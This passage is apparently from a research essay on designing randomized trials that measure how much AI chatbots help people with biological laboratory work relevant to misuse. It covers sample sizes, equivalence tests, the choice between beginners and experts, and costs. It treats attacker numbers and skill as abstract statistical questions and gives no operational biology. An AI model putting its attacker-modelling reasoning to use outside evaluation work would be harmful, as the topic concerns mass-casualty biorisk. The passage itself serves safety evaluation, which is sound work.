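Researchers can sort participants by skill and then divide each group evenly between the arms. If skill explains 30 percent of the variation in scores and the analysis accounts for it, the trial needs about 30 percent fewer people to detect the same effect. For trials with fewer than 500 participants, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends measuring subject knowledge and skill with AI beforehand, then assigning people in small balanced batches within each group.

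RAND did something similar by testing every kind of access in every scenario. If scores vary equally in both arms, the cells' published scores give a standard error of 0.55 points when the scenarios are ignored and 0.46 when the average differences between them are removed. Part of that gain is lost because, with only 12 cells, removing those differences leaves less data for estimating the noise.

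Active Site grouped people only by shift. The best known predictor of success was the reasoning test, but by a rough calculation the test explained only about a tenth of the variation in cell culture. Grouping people by their scores would have helped about as much as adding 15 participants. Grouping costs little and guards against chance imbalances between the trial arms, but it can't make up for a sample that is far too small unless researchers find a much better predictor.

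Active Site also combined its five tasks in a *hierarchical Bayesian model*. Such a model estimates AI's effect on each task and pulls the estimates towards their average, most strongly for the tasks with the least data. The estimates for rarely completed tasks therefore also draw on data from the other tasks. The model also allows for some participants being better than others at all the tasks.

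Borrowing information across tasks helps only if AI affects them in similar ways, and five tasks are too few to check this well. Hong and colleagues compared four versions of the model and chose the one that best predicted data left out of the fitting. All four gave similar estimates of the average effect but disagreed more about individual tasks, so the average is the more reliable result.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* emphasises description over hypothesis testing, but still favours larger samples because they are more likely to capture important behaviour. For example, if one user in ten makes a particular kind of mistake, the chance of seeing it at least once is 41 percent in a study of five people and 93 percent in a study of 25.

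### When a trial finds no significant difference

A nonsignificant result can't prove that AI made no difference, as Marcus pointed out about OpenAI's trial. Active Site's trial had too little power for such a result to be strong evidence against even a doubling of the odds of success. Suppose someone thought beforehand that AI was equally likely to have no effect or to double the odds. The trial had about a 95 percent chance of a nonsignificant result in the first case and a 64 percent chance in the second. On learning only that the result was nonsignificant, this person should lower the probability of a doubling from 50 percent to about 40 percent. If the alternative were a tripling, its probability should fall from 50 percent to about 22 percent.

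Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that their results could not rule out a risk. Yet they listed as a key finding that planning a biological attack was beyond the models' abilities, a much stronger claim than 12 cells could support on their own.

Confidence intervals make better use of the data. The 95 percent interval for RAND's trial runs from a loss of about 1.2 points with AI to a gain of about 0.8. This is fairly good evidence against an average improvement of more than a point, at least for teams like these and the models of 2023. A nonsignificant result can be informative if the interval excludes the effects that people were worried about.

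Active Site's interval for completing the core tasks has an upper limit of 2.62 times the control rate. At the observed control rate, that would mean about 17 percent of people with AI completing them. The pooled Bayesian estimate has the same upper limit by coincidence, but it is for a typical task and depends on the statistical model's assumptions. Both intervals are compatible with a doubling. They count against the fivefold increases that some people feared, but only for the AI models, training and time the participants had.

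The forecasters' answers give some idea of which effects matter for policy. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 5 percent succeeded without AI and 25 percent with it. Given that result, their median estimate of the chance of people causing a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. A trial of Active Site's size would have about a 97 percent chance of detecting such a gap, but it would be too small to reliably detect a smaller one that might still matter.

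When they learned the real results, their median estimate fell only from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Of the 65 who answered again, 30 didn't change their estimate and nine raised it.

A company that wants to claim a model is safe can use an *equivalence test*, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests considering when researchers expect little or no effect. The company must first set a threshold for how large a benefit would be unacceptable, then show that the upper end of the interval around its estimate is below that threshold. Only the upper end matters in a misuse trial, because AI that makes attackers less successful doesn't add to the risk. Active Site's result would have passed with a threshold of three times the control rate, but failed with a threshold of twice the control rate.

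This standard requires large samples when success is rare. If 6.6 percent of people succeed with or without AI, a trial needs close to 400 people per arm for an 80 percent chance of ruling out a doubling, compared with 250 to detect one. A small trial would usually fail to rule out a doubling, whereas under an ordinary significance test, a small sample makes it easier to report no significant effect.

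Trials in which nobody succeeds need the same caution. None of the 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview wrote a complete protocol, but if the true success rate were 22 percent, a group of 12 would still have no successes about one time in 20. McCaslin and colleagues ask companies to state what an uplift experiment does and doesn't have the power to show, particularly when limited resources have kept the sample small. For the Mythos Preview trial, a company could write that the result is consistent with a success rate of up to about one in five among such biologists.

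## Should a limited budget go to beginners or to experts?

The main laboratory trials have recruited beginners, while companies have mostly tested experts on written tasks. Nobody has published a test of whether AI helps experts at the laboratory bench. A funder with a few million dollars therefore has to choose between testing beginners again with newer models and testing experts in the laboratory.

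### The case for beginners

Beginners matter mainly because there are so many of them. Suppose one person in a million would try to kill millions of people if they could. That would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among 200,000 biology PhDs. Each malicious expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as each malicious beginner for the two groups to be equally dangerous.

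Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that people who want to carry out a biological attack rarely have the expertise and resources to do it. If AI supplies the expertise, many previously harmless people may become dangerous. In an essay quoted in the article, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries about this and also about experts becoming able to do more damage than before.

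Beginners are also easier to study. Active Site could define them with one simple rule about laboratory experience and fill its trial with people from the Boston area. The tasks followed established procedures, so it was fairly clear whether someone had succeeded.

Another reason, which Righetti gives in his account for METR, is that people disagreed about what beginners could do without AI. The forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected show how wide the disagreement was. Righetti thinks later results will be easier to interpret now that beginners' success rate without AI has been measured. If a future trial found that AI added 15 percentage points, for example, people would know the starting point. But this was a better reason to run the first trial than it is to run a second.

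The best reason for a second trial is that the models have changed. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the chat transcripts from Active Site's trial and found that the models often gave wrong advice. This held participants back, as did their lack of hands-on skill. Models from 2026 gave better advice, so beginners might now gain more from AI even if they are no more skilled.

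MATS's *Active Site*, a notice for a research fellowship, describes a new study of beginners in 2026 that should provide some of this evidence, including chat logs, weekly notebook entries and measures of progress on each task. Active Site hopes to use the data to estimate how the same people would have done with a different model, and to build a simulated laboratory for testing new models quickly. More trials with beginners would improve both tools, but researchers would need data from experts before trusting their predictions about experts.

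### The case for experts

Experts start closer to success than beginners. If an expert is missing one piece of knowledge, a single good answer may be enough. Even with perfect advice, a beginner has to learn to keep cells alive before attempting anything harder.

Experts are also better at noticing bad answers. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, Active Site's executive director, as saying that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Anthropic saw the same problem in its September 2026 tests of Mythos 5.1. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. Some quantities were wrong by a factor of ten, and some precise figures turned out to be guesses. Experts' advantage may shrink as models improve, because better answers need less checking.

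If AI makes experts dangerous first, a trial of beginners gives a late warning. By the time untrained people can finish difficult laboratory work with a chatbot, trained people may have been benefiting from the same model, or an earlier one, for a long time. A company that waited for a positive result from beginners before tightening its safeguards would act too late. No trial has reliably shown that experts gain more than beginners, but a smaller gain could be enough to make an expert dangerous.

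Past attackers also had training. People with graduate degrees led the biological weapons programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, and the FBI blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on a senior researcher at an American army biodefence laboratory. These cases are weaker evidence than they seem. Before chatbots, only trained people could get far enough to enter the historical record, so we can't infer from it who would try with AI's help. And Aum's biological attacks failed despite its members' degrees.

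Access to a laboratory may be a better reason to study trained people. Epoch AI describes the objection that well-equipped laboratories are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. It also describes the reply that many people already have access to one. Most of those people have scientific training. Active Site's trial gave participants a ready-made laboratory, which would be more realistic for trained biologists than it was for beginners.

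A trial is also more useful if its result could change a decision. Another result from beginners is unlikely to change Anthropic's protections, but the company is less sure about its higher threshold, which concerns scarce expertise. It judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of that threshold. Other companies, and governments deciding what to require of them, may still need results from beginners.

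### Numbers against skill

Whether the number of attackers or their skill matters more depends on how many steps an attack requires. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled a biological attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed. In their model, more powerful actors are more likely to succeed at each step, but there are far fewer of them. If an attack happened, the likely perpetrator would be a powerful actor, but weaker actors quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps falls.

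To see why, suppose there are 1,000 malicious beginners for every malicious expert, and that AI raises the chance of success at each step from 30 to 40 percent for beginners and from 90 to 95 percent for experts. The table shows the expected number of successes if everyone tries once.

| Steps needed | 1,000 beginners, no AI | 1,000 beginners, with AI | One expert, no AI | One expert, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
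| 6 | 0.73 | 4.10 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

With six steps, AI adds 3.4 successes among the beginners and 0.2 for the expert. With ten steps, it adds 0.1 among the beginners and 0.25 for the expert. The people and the help from AI are the same in both rows, so choosing which group to study involves guessing how many steps the chain has.

AI might also remove some steps, for example by doing design work that used to need a specialist. Under the model in *Who Should We Fear More*, this would shift the risk towards beginners. When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits actors most, so help with easy steps adds little. This is a reason to choose trial tasks based on what is most likely to stop each group, which may be handling cells for beginners and something quite different for experts.

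The model isn't enough on its own to answer the budget question. In the model, power includes money and staff as well as knowledge, so a powerful actor could be a government rather than a biologist working alone. The model also wasn't built to estimate how much a chatbot helps anyone.

### Has anyone planned a laboratory trial with experts?

As of early December 2026, no group has published such a trial, and none seems to have announced one. Active Site mentions expert uplift in its fellowship notice for MATS, but only among other areas it is considering.

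The closest thing to a plan for dividing a budget between beginners and experts is the British government's 2024 contract with Imperial College Projects for a laboratory trial of people with different levels of biology expertise. The UK AI Security Institute's public account of its laboratory studies gives results only for beginners.

OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* describes more advanced work, in which a model proposed improvements to a common laboratory technique and the ideas were then tested in the lab. This measures how good the model's ideas are, but doesn't show whether scientists do better with the model than without it.

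### Why an expert trial would be hard to run

A two-arm trial could easily need 150 experts, each available for several weeks. Even tests done on paper or a computer have used fewer experts. Hindustan Times reports that about three dozen leading experts took portions of the Virology Capabilities Test, and Anthropic compares its models with 57 specialists on a biological design task.

Experts also differ more than beginners do. A researcher with three years of laboratory work and a professor with twenty both count as experts, but they may need completely different help. When three chemistry experts tried Mythos 5.1, two rated its help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable expert, while the third rated it 0 on a scale from 0 to 4.

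A crossover design, which compares each expert with themselves, would account for much of this variation. It suits experts better than beginners because experts already know the basic techniques, so they would learn less from the first task that could help them with the second. Finding two tasks that are equally hard for people with such different backgrounds would be difficult.

Success is also harder to define for experts. A trial can grade beginners on how well they follow a known procedure, but the greater fear about experts is that AI will help them do something new. Graders may disagree about whether a new design would work. One solution is to ask experts to improve a standard, harmless technique. OpenAI chose its laboratory task partly because the result could be measured, and a trial could use the same kind of measurement to compare scientists with and without AI.

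What participants learn in a trial is also a greater risk with experts, who may lack only a few pieces of the knowledge needed to make a weapon. A beginner who learns some basic techniques is still a long way from making one. Ethics boards and biosafety committees would therefore have good reason to be stricter about trials with experts. Harmless or protective tasks, such as Anthropic's crop disease exercise, reduce this risk, but they may also be less informative, since someone who is good at designing a defence isn't necessarily good at planning an attack.

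Righetti accepts most of these difficulties. He expects trials of expert teams working on new designs to be substantially harder to run, because of the difficulty of recruiting participants and measuring success, and the need for more responsible oversight. But he thinks these problems can be overcome, and that researchers should begin piloting trial designs now so that they have time to improve them. This seems right, because Active Site badly misjudged in its pilots how hard its tasks would be for beginners, and there is no reason to expect a first attempt with experts to go better. Waiting would mean making such mistakes when the results are urgently needed.

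### What would equal statistical power cost?

Experts cost more than beginners, but a trial might need far fewer of them. If 40 percent of experts complete a task alone and 60 percent complete it with AI, a trial needs about 74 people in each arm to detect the difference with 80 percent power and a one-sided 5 percent significance threshold. By the same standard, it needs about 250 in each arm to detect a doubling among beginners from Active Site's 6.6 percent to 13.2 percent. The expert trial would therefore be cheaper unless each expert cost more than about 3.4 times as much as a beginner.

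At Active Site's average of $12,400 per participant, 500 beginners would cost about $6.2 million. Paying an expert $100 an hour for the same 148 hours would cost $14,800. Adding Active Site's estimated other costs brings the total to between $22,000 and $24,000 per expert, a little under twice the cost of a beginner. The trial of 148 experts would cost about $3.4 million, before any extra spending on vetting or security.

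This comparison probably makes the expert trial look better than it should, because some costs don't grow with the number of participants. If Active Site could have added beginners by spending more only on their pay, a trial with 500 of them would have cost $3.0 to $3.6 million, about the same as the expert trial. But its laboratory space was already limited, so the real figure is probably higher, between the two estimates.

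The result depends even more on the success rates, and the ones for experts are invented.

| Participants | Success alone | Success with AI | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 6.6% | 13.2% | 250 |
| Beginners | 6.6% | 19.8% | 78 |
| Experts | 40% | 60% | 74 |
| Experts | 40% | 50% | 303 |
| Experts | 80% | 90% | 155 |

If AI raised the experts' success rate by only 10 points, from 40 to 50 percent, the expert trial would need more people than the beginner trial. If AI instead tripled the beginners' success rate, the original expert trial would need almost as many people as the beginner trial, so experts would be worth choosing on these grounds only if they cost about the same per person as beginners.

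In the original example, AI multiplies the odds of success by nearly the same amount for experts (2.25) and beginners (2.15). Almost all of the difference in sample size therefore comes from the experts' higher success rate without AI.

A task of the wrong difficulty would remove this advantage. For example, most experts might complete Active Site's core tasks without help. Researchers would need a pilot to find a task that slightly under half of the experts could finish in the time available.

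### People in between

Trials could also recruit students who have taken a practical laboratory course. These students would be easier to recruit than PhD biologists and could attempt the same tasks as Active Site's beginners, so researchers could compare the results directly. If a quarter of the students succeeded without AI, and AI multiplied their odds of success by 2.15, their success rate would rise to about 42 percent. Detecting that increase would take about 95 people per arm.

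These students may also represent a plausible attacker better than complete beginners do. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that a lack of laboratory experience is weak protection because the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational skills. Active Site's results suggest that beginners don't learn such skills easily in eight weeks. If Jia and colleagues are right, a student who already has them has passed one of the main obstacles, and a trial would show how much AI helps with the others.

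Trials could also recruit people who are unusually skilled with AI. Zhang and colleagues found that novices often did worse than the models they were using, so better users might gain much more. A laboratory trial of AI-skilled people with no biology training would help show whether Active Site's participants failed because they used the models badly or because advice can't replace practice. It would need its own control arm, since these participants may also be better at searching the web and reading technical papers.

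Mixed teams most closely resemble an organised group. RAND and Anthropic have both used them for written plans, but neither tested whether AI could replace a missing member. A direct test would give some teams a biologist but no AI and others AI but no biologist, with the teams otherwise alike. If the teams with AI did as well, that would be good evidence that AI can substitute for the biologist. The test would be expensive because each team counts as one result. With the success rates from the expert example, it would need 74 teams of three in each arm, or 444 people in total.

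Active Site is already studying beginners again, so the next few million dollars would probably be better spent on trained students and a small pilot with experts. At Active Site's average cost per participant, a trial with 190 students would cost about $2.4 million. A crossover pilot might need only 37 experts to detect a rise in the success rate from 40 to 60 percent, if the correlation between each person's results on the two tasks were 0.5. Paying each expert for 148 hours across both tasks would add about $550,000, plus laboratory costs. Together, the two studies would cost roughly half the $6.2 million estimated for 500 beginners. Even if the pilot couldn't measure uplift precisely, it would provide the first real figure for how often experts succeed without AI.
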